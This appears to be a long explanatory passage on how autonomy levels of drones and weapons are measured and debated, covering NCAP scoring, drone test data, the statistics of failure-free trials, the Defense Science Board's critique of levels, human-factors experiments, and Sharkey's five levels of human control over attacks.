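ALFUS describes how to combine scores, but evaluators still need tests to produce them. A test of an uncrewed vehicle can measure how often a person intervenes, how well the vehicle does its task, or how hard the conditions are. A high score on one implies little about the others. For example, a drone may cross an empty field unaided but land 40 metres from its target. Another may fly through a ruined building without hitting anything because a skilled pilot is steering it.

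An observer can measure interventions with a tally sheet and a stopwatch, but the number of interventions and their total time can rank vehicles differently. If vehicle A needs ten interventions of six seconds each in an hour-long trial, and vehicle B needs one of ten minutes, B does better by number and A by time. Both measures also depend on the operator. A nervous operator takes over before anything has gone wrong, while an inattentive one improves the vehicle's figures by letting mistakes pass. The example drone would have a perfect record after a jammer cut its link, because nobody could intervene. Testers therefore also need to record when someone should have intervened and didn't.

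Autonomy is harder for outsiders to measure than for testers. According to *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024), designers can specify a system's level of autonomy, but observers can't measure it once the system is in use, and the system may behave more or less autonomously than designed. Inspectors checking weapons under a treaty would face the same difficulty.

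### Scoring a vehicle from its components

Phillip Durst and Wendell Gray, who worked at a US Army engineering research centre in Vicksburg, Mississippi, wanted a measure of autonomy that didn't depend on a particular mission. With Michael Trentini, they developed the Non-Contextual Autonomy Potential (NCAP), first for ground vehicles, in *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (2011). Their 2013 paper, *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level*, argued that existing models required extensive field testing but gave a level for only one task and environment, and proposed testing the vehicle's components instead.

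NCAP divides a vehicle's work into perception, modelling, planning and execution. A drone that has sensors but builds no model from their data is at level 0. At level 1 it builds a model, for example by detecting objects in its camera images. At level 2 it also plans routes, but a person has to choose one. At level 3 it carries out its plan without help. The original formula adds this level to a score for the components:

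NCAP = autonomy level (0 to 3) + component performance

In *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), Hertel, Donald and colleagues applied NCAP to seven small drones. They calculated component performance from ten features, including flight time, charging time, weight, top speed, and the number of sensors and preprogrammed behaviours. NCAP doesn't specify how to combine the features, so they tried five ways. Four convert the features to a common scale and add them up. The fifth raises each feature to the power of its assigned weighting and multiplies the results.

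With equal weights, all five methods gave the highest component score to the same drone, the Skydio X2D. But the Flyability Elios 2, a drone in a protective cage, came anywhere from second to seventh. (The 2021 paper used letters instead of names, but the university later published the same figures with the names.)

Adding the level to the component score also means that the choice of scoring method can change which vehicle ranks higher, because the level is a rank and the component score can be on almost any scale. The Elios 2 is at level 1 and the Teal Golden Eagle is at level 0. One of the summing methods gives them component scores of 0.17 and 0.39, so the Elios 2 ranks higher, with a total of 1.17 to the Golden Eagle's 0.39. The multiplying method gives them component scores of 2.29 and 3.81, so the Golden Eagle ranks higher, with a total of 3.81 to the Elios 2's 3.29.

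Hertel and colleagues also objected to the addition, so they plotted the level and the component score as two coordinates and measured each drone's distance from zero. The plot shows both numbers, but the distance still combines them. With the multiplying method and the team's own weights, the Golden Eagle, at level 0, is 5.0 from zero, while the Cleo Dronut, at level 3, is 4.4 from zero.

A buyer could still use component tests to screen out unsuitable vehicles before paying for field trials, but these tests can't show whether a vehicle will succeed. A vehicle that fails its mission completely, but without help, has the same NCAP level as one that succeeds (roboticlab.eu). In *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems*, Durst, Gray and colleagues (2014) later proposed a separate measure that predicts how well a vehicle will perform a given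 mission at a given level of autonomy. They compared its prediction with field tests of a drone tracking a target. The measure allows for performance to fall as autonomy rises.

### Small drones in a mock prison

The University of Massachusetts Lowell found an example of this when it tested eight small drones on behalf of the US Army for use underground and inside buildings. The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* covers more than 230 tests that used 20 methods to measure qualities such as radio range through walls, battery life, collision resistance, navigation and mapping. The team flew the drones in its own laboratory and at Muscatatuck, a military training centre with mock city buildings.

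One course was a prison hallway 46 metres long and 2.4 metres wide. Each trial began in a dark cell with metal bars. The drone had to turn into the hallway, fly to a dark room containing a desk and a bookshelf, and come back. Six of the eight drones completed every trial when an operator flew them by hand. The Vantage Vesper completed a quarter of its trials, and the team didn't fly the Golden Eagle there because it was unstable indoors.

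The Skydio X2D could also fly itself to points that the operator marked on a touch screen. It completed every trial when the operator flew it by hand, but only a quarter of them when it flew itself. In a short outdoor passage it succeeded every time in both modes, but was a third slower when flying itself.

The drones ranked differently on different courses. The Parrot ANAFI completed every trial in the prison hallway and on a stairwell, but in a vertical shaft six metres high it completed half of its descents and none of its ascents. The tiny FLIR Black Hornet completed every trial in the shaft but only two-thirds of those on the stairs. The Elios 2 completed every trial, despite having the lowest component score of the seven drones under the multiplying method.

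The team also planned to test how well drones avoid obstacles by themselves, which is one of the most useful autonomous functions for flying inside a building. It published no results, because several of the drones could not reliably do this indoors and a failed test might have destroyed them.

### Rankings with and without a task

The university ranked the drones' autonomy from both their components and their performance in six tasks. The task score uses the three axes of ALFUS. In *Contextual Autonomy Evaluation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Subterranean Environments* (2023), Donald, Gavriel and colleagues calculated this score with fuzzy logic, which allows a measurement to belong partly to two categories. In an example from the *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), a 3-degree tilt counts as partly "low" and partly "medium". A set of rules then turns the categories into a score, giving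 more credit for harder conditions.

The table shows both results for the seven drones that have them. The component scores use the multiplying method with equal weights.

| Drone | NCAP level | Component score (rank) | Task score (rank) | Tasks scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skydio X2D | 3 | 4.63 (1) | 0.77 (7) | 4 |
| Teal Golden Eagle | 0 | 3.81 (2) | 0.95 (1) | 2 |
| Vantage Vesper | 0 | 3.56 (3) | 0.87 (3) | 5 |
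| Parrot ANAFI | 3 | 3.48 (4) | 0.80 (6) | 6 |
| Lumenier Nighthawk | 0 | 2.60 (5) | 0.92 (2) | 4 |
| Cleo Dronut | 3 | 2.48 (6) | 0.82 (5) | 6 |
| Flyability Elios 2 | 1 | 2.29 (7) | 0.85 (4) | 6 |

The three drones at level 0 have the highest task scores, and the three at level 3 have the lowest. This doesn't show that autonomy makes drones worse at these tasks, because the handbook's method leaves out any task that a drone didn't complete, so the drones were scored on different sets of tasks. The Golden Eagle was scored only on taking off and landing. Its score is the highest partly because it was too unstable to attempt anything harder.

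Taking off and landing are the only tasks for which all seven drones have scores. On the average of these two, the Parrot rises from sixth place to tie for first with the Elios 2, and the Golden Eagle falls to third. The university partly guarded against the problem by requiring at least three tests before it named a drone among the best. Small differences in the table also deserve little weight. The published score for the Elios 2 is 0.85, but a plain average of its six task scores is 0.88, which would put it ahead of the Vesper.

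The component ranking has a different weakness, which is that drones can rank highly for features that have little to do with whether they can do anything without a pilot. The university named four drones as the best for "non-contextual autonomy", and two of them, the Golden Eagle and the Vesper, are at level 0. Those two ranked highly because of features such as long flight times and high top speeds.

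A buyer would learn more from the separate results than from either ranking. A result such as "It completed every trial in the hallway by hand and a quarter of them by itself" gives the task, the conditions and the person's part. Standard test courses would let different laboratories produce comparable results. ASTM's *New Test Method for Evaluating Aerial Response Robot Capabilities*, a proposed standard for flying through confined spaces, follows the same there-and-back procedure and notes that no standard yet exists for doing this indoors.

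### What 300 successful trials show

A completion rate of 100% can come from very few flights. The university flew each drone five times in several of its tests. A drone that fails 45% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing all five flights.

If a drone fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A higher failure rate would make 300 trials without a failure even less likely, so testers who see this result can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

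| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The row for 90 trials matches a real test, in which the university flew the Elios 2 at walls, fences, mesh and doors 90 times and it kept flying every time. The upper limit of 3.3% on the failure rate applies to that mixture of obstacles. The limit for any single obstacle could be much higher, because none accounted for more than 25 of the runs.

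A limit of 1% may be good enough for a camera drone, but if an army launched 1,000 of the example drones, a failure rate just under 1% could mean nearly ten attacks on the wrong vehicle. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and each complete trial destroys a drone. Testers could save the drones by breaking off each attack before impact, but then they wouldn't test the end of the dive.

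The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers fly 300 searches over the same ten vehicles on the same sunny afternoon, the drone's classifier receives nearly the same pictures each time. In the worst case, the 300 flights provide only as much evidence as ten independent trials, and the upper limit is 26%.

Some failures are too rare for such a test to find. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 coalition sorties. At that rate, a test with 300 friendly aircraft would have about a 1.5% chance of producing even one such mistake.

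### Adversaries and software updates

Even 3,000 successes are evidence only about the conditions the testers sampled, and an enemy has good reason to create different ones. Suppose the example drone mistakes half of all tractors under tarpaulins for tanks, and that one vehicle in 1,000 in the test area is a tractor under a tarpaulin. Its failure rate is then 0.05% per vehicle, and it has an 86% chance of classifying 300 vehicles without a mistake. If an enemy discovers the weakness and covers every tractor in the district, the same drone's failure rate on tractors rises to 50%.

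Random sampling works for weather but not for an enemy, who will look for weaknesses in the drone's classifier. Testers can partly make up for this by hiring a team to act as the enemy and try to fool the drone. This is a good way to find faults, but it can't show how often the drone would fail in war, because nobody knows how often the real enemy will think of the same tricks.

Jamming is a more predictable threat, and testers can measure its effects. The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel, 2025) describes tests of whether drones could return automatically to their starting point. The Skydio X2D came back to within 2 metres using satellite navigation, but missed by 41 metres using its cameras and motion sensors, as it might have to if an enemy jammed the satellite signals. The Defense Science Board warned in 2012 that most American experience with uncrewed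 systems came from "benign threat environments", where nobody challenged US control of the air.

Software updates also weaken the evidence, because the 300 trials covered only one version of the software. An engineer may be able to argue that the trials still apply to the classifier after a small correction to the battery display. That is harder to argue after the classifier is retrained on new pictures, since retraining can improve the drone's results on most vehicles and make them worse on a few. The university warned that its own results were benchmarks from one point in time and might change with updates.

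Armed forces can't avoid the problem by freezing the software. The Defense Science Board considered upgrades to existing vehicles essential for new missions, and a drone whose software never changes gives the enemy more time to learn its weaknesses. Repeating the old tests after each update can catch faults in functions that used to work, but it won't find new weaknesses that those tests don't cover.

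The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons addresses both problems without using numbered levels. It requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, and further testing after a system is changed. These requirements don't remove the statistical limit, but they suit weapons better than a target level would, because a tester can check what a drone does when someone jams it.

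For this reason, testing before use may need to be supplemented by checks during use. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) recommended designing systems so that people or other machines can easily tell whether a system is still working within its "envelope of competence", and can act if it isn't. While its link is working, the example drone could warn its operator that the vehicles below look unlike any in its training pictures. Once the link is jammed, the drone would have to detect the mismatch and call off the attack by itself.

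## The Defense Science Board's case against levels

In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts, advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. The Board's reports do not state official policy, and the Pentagon can ignore them.

A task force of twelve people did the work. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), a set of slides on the findings, lists its members. Robin Murphy, a roboticist known for work on rescue robots, and James Shields, an engineer who ran Draper Laboratory, led the task force. The other members included David Woods, who studies how people work with machines, and three retired generals and admirals.

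The Pentagon had asked the Board to find ways to use autonomy "more aggressively", and to identify its weaknesses and the obstacles to it. The Board concluded that the armed forces made too little use of functions that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing. It objected to levels because it thought they got in the way of useful autonomy.

### Four objections

The Defense Science Board argued that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on the joint work of person and machine. A team that wants to reach the next level asks which functions to add to the vehicle. But a mission also depends on things the levels don't cover, such as a display showing the operator whether the vehicle is still pursuing the right priorities. If designers leave these out, the armed forces must fill the gaps with extra people, and operators have little reason to trust the vehicle.

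Levels also imply discrete steps, whereas the Board saw autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to a system that does most things itself under loose supervision.

A third problem is that levels encourage designers to assign one level to a whole vehicle for a whole mission. In practice, a vehicle performs many functions at once. People and computers divide the work differently for each function, and the division can change during the mission. The Board pointed out that such a vehicle can be at several levels at the same time.

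Finally, planners had turned a descriptive vocabulary into a development plan. Sheridan's list describes how a person and a computer are interacting at a given moment. (The Board traces it to early work for NASA, although the Office of Naval Research sponsored the 1978 report.) The Pentagon's roadmaps treated the levels as milestones of increasing difficulty, but a higher level is not necessarily harder to build. A landmine would be near the top of Sheridan's list, yet it is much easier to build than a program in the middle that proposes good routes and waits for approval.

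The Board also thought that a scale ending in full autonomy fed an "us versus the computer" attitude among commanders, who should understand that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. Levels could have this effect and still be accurate. The comparison with soldiers is also weak, because a soldier who loses radio contact can still notice that an order no longer makes sense, and the example drone can't.

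### Evidence from Predator

The Board reported that it was "not uncommon" for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol, which keeps a drone over an area around the clock. The Pentagon's estimate of about 27 per patrol counted only pilots. The 170 figure is often useful in arguments about the real cost of "unmanned" aircraft, but it has little bearing on levels of autonomy.

The Board itself used the number to show how demand had outgrown a design. Planners had expected 20 patrols looking for particular targets, but commanders came to want 85, with sensors that covered whole areas day and night. Levels can hardly have caused the problem, because Predator first flew in 1994, six years before the Air Force Research Laboratory supplied its scale of autonomy levels.

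The Board also found that Predator collected so much data that the armed forces needed 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. This supports the objection about joint work, since the Air Force's ladder left out both the analysts and the soldiers they served. Another finding was that 30% of Predator's operating costs "could be reduced" if the aircraft took off and landed by itself. That does not strengthen the case against levels, because an engineer who believed in levels would have recommended the same change.

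The report also mentions deaths from friendly fire, citing Hawley's work on Patriot. But Patriot's automatic mode came from an earlier missile defence system, not from a scale of autonomy.

The Board's direct evidence against levels is that its members saw services, and even groups within one service, spend a good deal of time and money on competing definitions. The members had wide access, and their account is credible. It shows that the debate was wasteful, but the Board doesn't show that levels produced bad designs. It names no vehicle that turned out worse because its designers followed a scale, and it doesn't compare programmes that used levels with those that didn't.

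### Three views and five trade-offs

In place of levels, the Board proposed that designers examine every system from three angles.

The first is the chain of command. A pilot or sensor operator controls one vehicle, a section leader plans missions and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander plans for the whole situation. Designers list the mental work at each rank and decide whether a person, a computer, or both should do it. The Board found that most autonomy had gone into controlling the vehicle. Commanders still matched dozens of aircraft with dozens of targets largely by hand.

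Designers then consider each phase of the mission in turn. A computer might plan the route before take-off, check during the flight for signs that the plan has become obsolete, and sort the data on the way home. Most development had concentrated on the routine middle of the mission.

The last view covers five trade-offs that affect the whole system. The Board compared autonomy, which expands what a system can do, to a balloon that can burst if designers neglect any of these trade-offs.

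| Trade-off | What designers must balance | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best performance in expected conditions, and the ability to cope with surprises | The system is brittle |
| Plans | Following a plan efficiently, and checking whether it still makes sense | The system persists with the wrong plan |
| Impact | Central control, and action by many separate units | Coordination costs too much |
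| Perspectives | Close views of one place, and a picture of the whole area | People get too much data and decide slowly |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals, and long-term goals | People and machines stop working well together |

(One list in the report seems to swap the definitions of "impact" and "perspectives". The table follows the longer explanations.)

The example drone can illustrate the trade-off over plans, using invented numbers. Suppose scouts have seen tanks in the northern half of the drone's search area. In 30 minutes the drone can fly over the whole area once or the northern half twice. Each pass over a tank has a 60% chance of detecting it. If the passes are independent, two passes have an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) of detecting it at least once.

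Searching only the north is therefore better if the tanks are still there. If they have moved south, searching only the north has no chance of finding them, while searching the whole area still has a 60% chance. The two plans are equally likely to find the tanks when the probability that they are still in the north is 0.60/0.84, or about 71%.

Reports from a battlefield go out of date quickly, so the designers need to decide who will notice if the tanks move. While the link works, the operator might hear that they have moved and send the drone south, provided the designers have included a command for this. Once the link is jammed, the drone would keep searching the north unless the designers had made it switch to the whole area whenever it loses the link. These choices could determine whether the mission succeeds, but they don't affect the drone's level on the 1978 list or the Air Force's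 ladder.

The framework raises better questions than a ladder of levels does, but it gives little help in answering them. The Board called it a "candidate" and a "point of departure". The framework had no measure of brittleness or of the burden of coordination, and Murphy and Shields listed creating such measures among the tasks for the Pentagon. A manager could use the framework to find a gap in a design, but not to show that one design was better than another.

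### Which scales the objections hit

The Board attacked levels in general, but its objections apply much better to some scales than to others.

| Objection | Hits | Largely misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the computer | The Air Force's ladder, which lists what aircraft can do | The ten levels of 1978, which describe the person's part as well |
| Discrete steps | Summary tables such as the 0 to 10 of ALFUS | Steps that exist in the equipment, such as Patriot's two engagement modes |
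| One level for a whole vehicle | The Air Force's ladder and the wording of the Pentagon's 2011 table | The four-stage model, and any level given to a single function |
| A description turned into a plan | The roadmap charts | Any scale that people use only to describe |

The objection about attention still partly applies to the 1978 list, which shows who selects and who approves but not whether the operator can see enough to approve sensibly.

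Of the Board's objections, the one to discrete steps is the weakest for weapons. A crew either has to press a button before a missile launches or doesn't, although many other aspects of autonomy do vary by degrees, such as how much of the information a computer filters. The Board's continuum, from complete human control to loose supervision, also still places all systems on a single line, so each must be more or less autonomous than every other.

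The Board was right that one level can't describe a whole vehicle, but this doesn't justify giving up levels. A vehicle can be at several levels at once only if each of its functions has a level. The objection therefore supports rating functions separately, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already proposed in 2000.

The planners are at fault for treating the levels as a development plan, since Sheridan and Verplank never suggested that engineers should work up through their list. The Board's arguments discredit a single scale of levels for vehicles, especially one with dates attached, but do not justify its advice to abandon levels altogether.

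### The Pentagon after 2012

The Board had more influence on research plans than on vocabulary. In March 2015 the Pentagon group that coordinated autonomy research across the services briefed industry on its roadmap, which covered machine perception and reasoning, collaboration between people and machines, teams of machines, and testing. None of these is a level of autonomy, and they closely match the four areas that the Board had recommended for research in 2012.

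The Board's 2016 study continued in this direction, sorting its forecasts under sensing, thinking and deciding, acting, and teaming. Like Clough in 2002, it also separated automated systems from autonomous ones, which have choices to make. That distinction amounts to a two-step scale, although the Board didn't present it as one.

Levels survived elsewhere in the government. In 2015 the Air Force published *Autonomous Horizons*, a report on teams of people and machines. Mica Endsley's company, SA Technologies, lists her as the author, and she has been one of the main defenders of levels. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) has an appendix on levels of automation that cites the Board's 2016 study. The appendix reports that manufacturers in each industry have established their own levels, and warns that levels for cars do not transfer directly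 to ships.

### Interdependence as an alternative

Some researchers opposed levels before the Board did. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues observed that nearly every approach to human-robot cooperation used levels of autonomy as its benchmark. They proposed a method called coactive design, which starts from interdependence, meaning what the person and the machine each need from the other.

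A designer using this method takes each part of a task and asks who could do it, who could help, and what the two would need to know about each other. The person must be able to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it. The machine may need similar things from the person.

Two versions of the example drone could both need an operator's approval, which would put both at level 5 on the ten-level scale. The first shows a red box around a vehicle and the words "tank, 91%". The second also shows a close-up, the next most likely classification, and the number of seconds left to decide. If the vehicle is really a tractor, an operator is much more likely to recognise it with the second drone. Coactive design accounts for this difference, which the level leaves out.

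In 2013 Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and Woods discussed the Board's report in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They called the recommendation on levels one of the report's most striking and added their own reasons for it. Woods had served on the task force, so the article extends the Board's case and is not an independent check on it.

Bradshaw and colleagues' main contribution is to separate two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a job without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A machine can have much of one and little of the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their engineers allowed, because a mistake would have been very expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the opposite case over-trust, where people give a machine more freedom than its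 abilities justify.

The example drone falls into the second category after jamming. Nobody controls it, so it is highly self-directed, but it can't reliably tell a tank from a tractor under a tarpaulin. Anyone using a single ranking would have to decide whether the drone is more autonomous than a capable rover under tight control. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that levels aren't even consistently ordinal, which is true of a scale that mixes the two meanings but not of one that covers only who must approve an attack.

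They also reject the idea that a machine takes over part of a person's work and leaves the rest unchanged. Automation gives people new work, such as setting goals for the machine and watching its progress. Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems" also holds that people use every improvement to demand more, faster work. This law fits the growth from 20 drone patrols to 85 well, and explains the 170 people better than levels do.

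The Board expects too much of a scale in some of its other objections. It complains, for example, that levels don't help a designer turn an analysis of people's work into software. But geologists find a scale of mineral hardness useful even though it doesn't help anyone dig a mine.

*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* uses Bradshaw and colleagues' distinction between self-direction and self-sufficiency, treating both as minimum requirements for an autonomous system. Contrary to their advice, it then proposes a way to measure the system's level of autonomy.

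### Whether levels predict anything

The Board's and Bradshaw's objections are mostly conceptual. Human-factors researchers also disagree about the empirical question of whether levels can predict how well people will perform. They debated it in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises.

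David Kaber, who had run the 1999 experiment on levels with Endsley, wrote the opening article. He accepted that experiments had given conflicting results and wanted to repair levels by making them more detailed. He later explained in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019) that each level should come with a description of its likely effects on people's performance, workload and awareness, in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

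Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning replied that researchers had already had 65 years to show that levels were useful, counting from the first lists of what people and machines do best. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they took the four of the 18 pooled experiments whose participants weren't students and added one of their own with licensed nuclear operators. The correlation between level of automation and routine performance was +1 in one of the five studies, −0.82 in another and zero in the other three. They saw little evidence that levels predicted anything in complex work.

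The five studies fail to support the predictions, but the zeros don't refute them. Jamieson and Skraaning followed the original team's method, which ranks two designs differently only if the difference between them is statistically significant. Studies of experts are usually small, because experts are hard to recruit, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning's reports from industry are more persuasive. According to a US aviation working group, several airlines began with policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy. They learned from experience that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids on and off in many combinations, so they changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone there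 found levels useful, and nobody said yes. Both reports concern levels for a whole system, so they support the Board's objection to single levels but don't show whether a level for one function is useful.

Jamieson and Skraaning also criticise Kaber's reasons for keeping levels, which were that they are "handy" and that researchers have nothing better ready to offer designers. The second reason is poor if levels mislead people, because a misleading framework can be worse than none. Designers would do better to use levels only to list their options.

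Sheridan, who had started the work on levels, doubted that the division of work between people and machines could become a science. In a reply quoted by EE World Online, he wrote that the design of large systems would remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". His view fits the 1978 report, which offered the levels as an aid to thinking.

Endsley defended levels as one choice among several. According to Kaber, Endsley accepts that levels are useful but wants a model with a broader range of factors. Endsley had published such a model the year before in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). It includes the level, the design of the display, when control shifts between person and machine, and how finely the person can direct the machine. Endsley calls the loss of awareness that comes with more reliable automation the "automation conundrum".

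Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* includes a chart that gives each function, such as guidance or targeting, its own level on a range from fully manual to fully autonomous. The level for a task can change as needs change. This answers the Board's complaint about whole vehicles and whole missions, but it also makes levels more complicated, and much of their appeal was their simplicity.

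Christopher Wickens, who had helped create the four-stage model, defended its predictions in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argued that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others. The model's central prediction is the trade-off between better routine work and worse recovery, which Wickens named the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder.

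### The test in a nuclear control room

In 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning published their nuclear experiment as a test of the lumberjack effect. Crews in a simulated control room carried out procedures with a computer's help, at four degrees of automation. A valve sometimes failed to close. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling this failure, and it improved their measured awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

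Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised several objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). The most important is that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation breaks down, but here the valve failed while the computer went on helping. It would not be surprising if more help made a faulty valve easier to handle.

They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment had few crews, and it didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show the first half of the trade-off. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

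The objection about the valve is convincing, and it matters for weapons. A Patriot crew needs to know how automation affects its response to a wrong classification as well as to a broken launcher, and the nuclear experiment is relevant only to the launcher. Wickens and colleagues nevertheless admitted that their own evidence came mostly from laboratories and that it was still unclear whether the effect extends to real work.

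Researchers then turned to what counts as a failure. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson published a classification of the ways automation can fail, for use in designing experiments. Fifteen commentaries followed, and Skraaning and Jamieson replied with a list of where they and the commentators agreed and disagreed. This should help, since researchers can't settle whether more automation makes failures worse until they agree on which failures they mean.

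Some designers hope to avoid the trade-off. NASA slides on the lumberjack effect raise the question of whether transparency (showing operators what the automation is doing) could improve their response to failures without reducing the benefits of automation. If so, two systems at the same level could differ greatly in safety, as Johnson and colleagues would expect.

### Levels alongside other methods

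By 2019 Kaber no longer relied on levels alone, and recommended using them at the start of a project to identify feasible ways of dividing the work, then applying other methods as the design became more detailed. One of these was coactive design, to be used from the detailed design onwards and again to refine prototypes. This order is sensible because stating an option as a level is quick, while analysing interdependence takes more work and needs more information about what the person and the machine can do.

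van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, take a similar approach to uncrewed naval boats. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and use levels as a shared language for engineers, commanders and policy-makers. They started from a NASA scale with eight levels, gave each level a name, and stated whether the person is in, on or out of the loop.

The team first designed two control screens for a surveillance mission. With "task delegation", at level 4, the computer ranks possible tasks and the operator selects one. With "goal delegation", at level 6, the operator sets goals, and the computer chooses tasks and starts them. Two naval experts tried both as the time pressure increased, and neither level was clearly better. The team then combined them, using level 6 mainly for gathering and interpreting information and level 4 for decisions and dangerous actions.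 Two more experts confirmed that different steps called for different levels. Four experts are very few, but their preference agrees with the Board's view that functions need to be treated separately.

The names still leave some ambiguity. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe the person at level 4 as "in the loop", but the computer proceeds with its own task if the operator doesn't choose one in time, which is usually called "on the loop". In their description of the combined design, dangerous actions require a person's approval, but in a more detailed description the boat can also act when a visible countdown runs out. An officer and an engineer could therefore agree on level 4 while one expects the boat to wait when nobody answers and the other expects it to act.

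## Sharkey's five levels of human control over weapons

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, cut Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels to five for the talks on autonomous weapons that began in Geneva in 2014. Diplomats hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Sharkey's scale covers only decisions to attack. If nobody responds to the machine, it waits at level 3 but attacks at level 4.

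Governments were already promising to keep a human "in the loop" or to keep weapons "under human control". Sharkey and Brehm pointed out in *Losing control of our humanity* (2014) that these promises could mean as little as having a person press a button to start an attack or program a weapon for a mission. Sharkey's scale therefore ranks what the person does rather than what the machine does.

### From ten levels to five

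The table paraphrases the 2018 version and adds the nearest of the ten levels in their 2000 wording.

| Level | What the person does | Nearest of the ten levels | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program provides | 2 and 3 | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected, before the attack | 4 and 5 | Unacceptable |
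| 4 | Has a restricted time to veto the program's target | 6 | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Nothing, because the program selects the target and attacks | 7 to 10 | Unacceptable |

The top four of the ten levels, which differ mainly in what the computer reports afterwards, become one.

Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, tied the levels to research on human decision-making and argued that they would make it clearer who is responsible for an attack. The verdicts have stayed the same since 2014, but the wording of level 1 has changed. In 2014 the person "engages with and selects a target". In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey's 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the person deliberates about a target instead. The older wording was awkward, since "engage" normally means "attack" in military English, but it specified who selects the target, which the newer wording doesn't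 do. An operator who thinks for ten minutes about a target that a program picked, and then approves it, fits both level 1 and level 3 of the 2018 list.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) altered level 4 in a version of the list they call only slightly modified. Their level 4 describes a supervisor who can override the program and abort the attack, but it doesn't mention a restricted time. An operator with half an hour to object is at level 4 on their list but has no obvious place on Sharkey's.

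### Fast and slow thinking

Sharkey's verdicts rest mainly on the distinction between fast and slow thinking, which Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). People use fast, automatic thinking for routine or well-practised tasks, such as riding a bicycle, but need slower, deliberate thinking for tasks such as making a diplomatic decision. Slow thinking takes attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Fast thinking comes first, and overriding it takes some effort.

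Sharkey describes four ways in which fast thinking can mislead someone who supervises a weapon. The operator may settle on one reading of an ambiguous scene and suppress doubt. They may invent causes and intentions, and so think that people loading rakes onto a truck are loading rifles. They may accept a suggestion and then notice whatever confirms it, a tendency that includes automation bias. They may also fail to consider missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle may look hostile to an operator who hasn't seen the wolf among his goats.

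At level 2, a rushed or distracted operator could miss that a listed target is illegitimate, and ranking the list makes this more likely because people tend to take the top item. At level 3, the program offers only one target, and Sharkey expects operators to accept it without looking for evidence against it. At level 4, the short time to veto gives operators even less chance to doubt the program's choice.

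Sharkey also has a legal objection to level 4. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. A weapon at level 4 attacks unless someone objects, so if the operator is in doubt and does nothing, the attack goes ahead. This objection doesn't apply to level 3, where the weapon doesn't attack if the operator hesitates. The case against level 3 is therefore almost entirely psychological, and it depends on how often operators approve targets they should refuse.

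### Five conditions for meaningful control

The 2018 paper ends with five conditions that a commander or operator should meet:

1. full awareness of the target area and its context when starting a specific attack;
2. the ability to notice and react to changes since the attack was planned, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. active thought about the attack;
4. enough time to deliberate on what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack may do;
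5. a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

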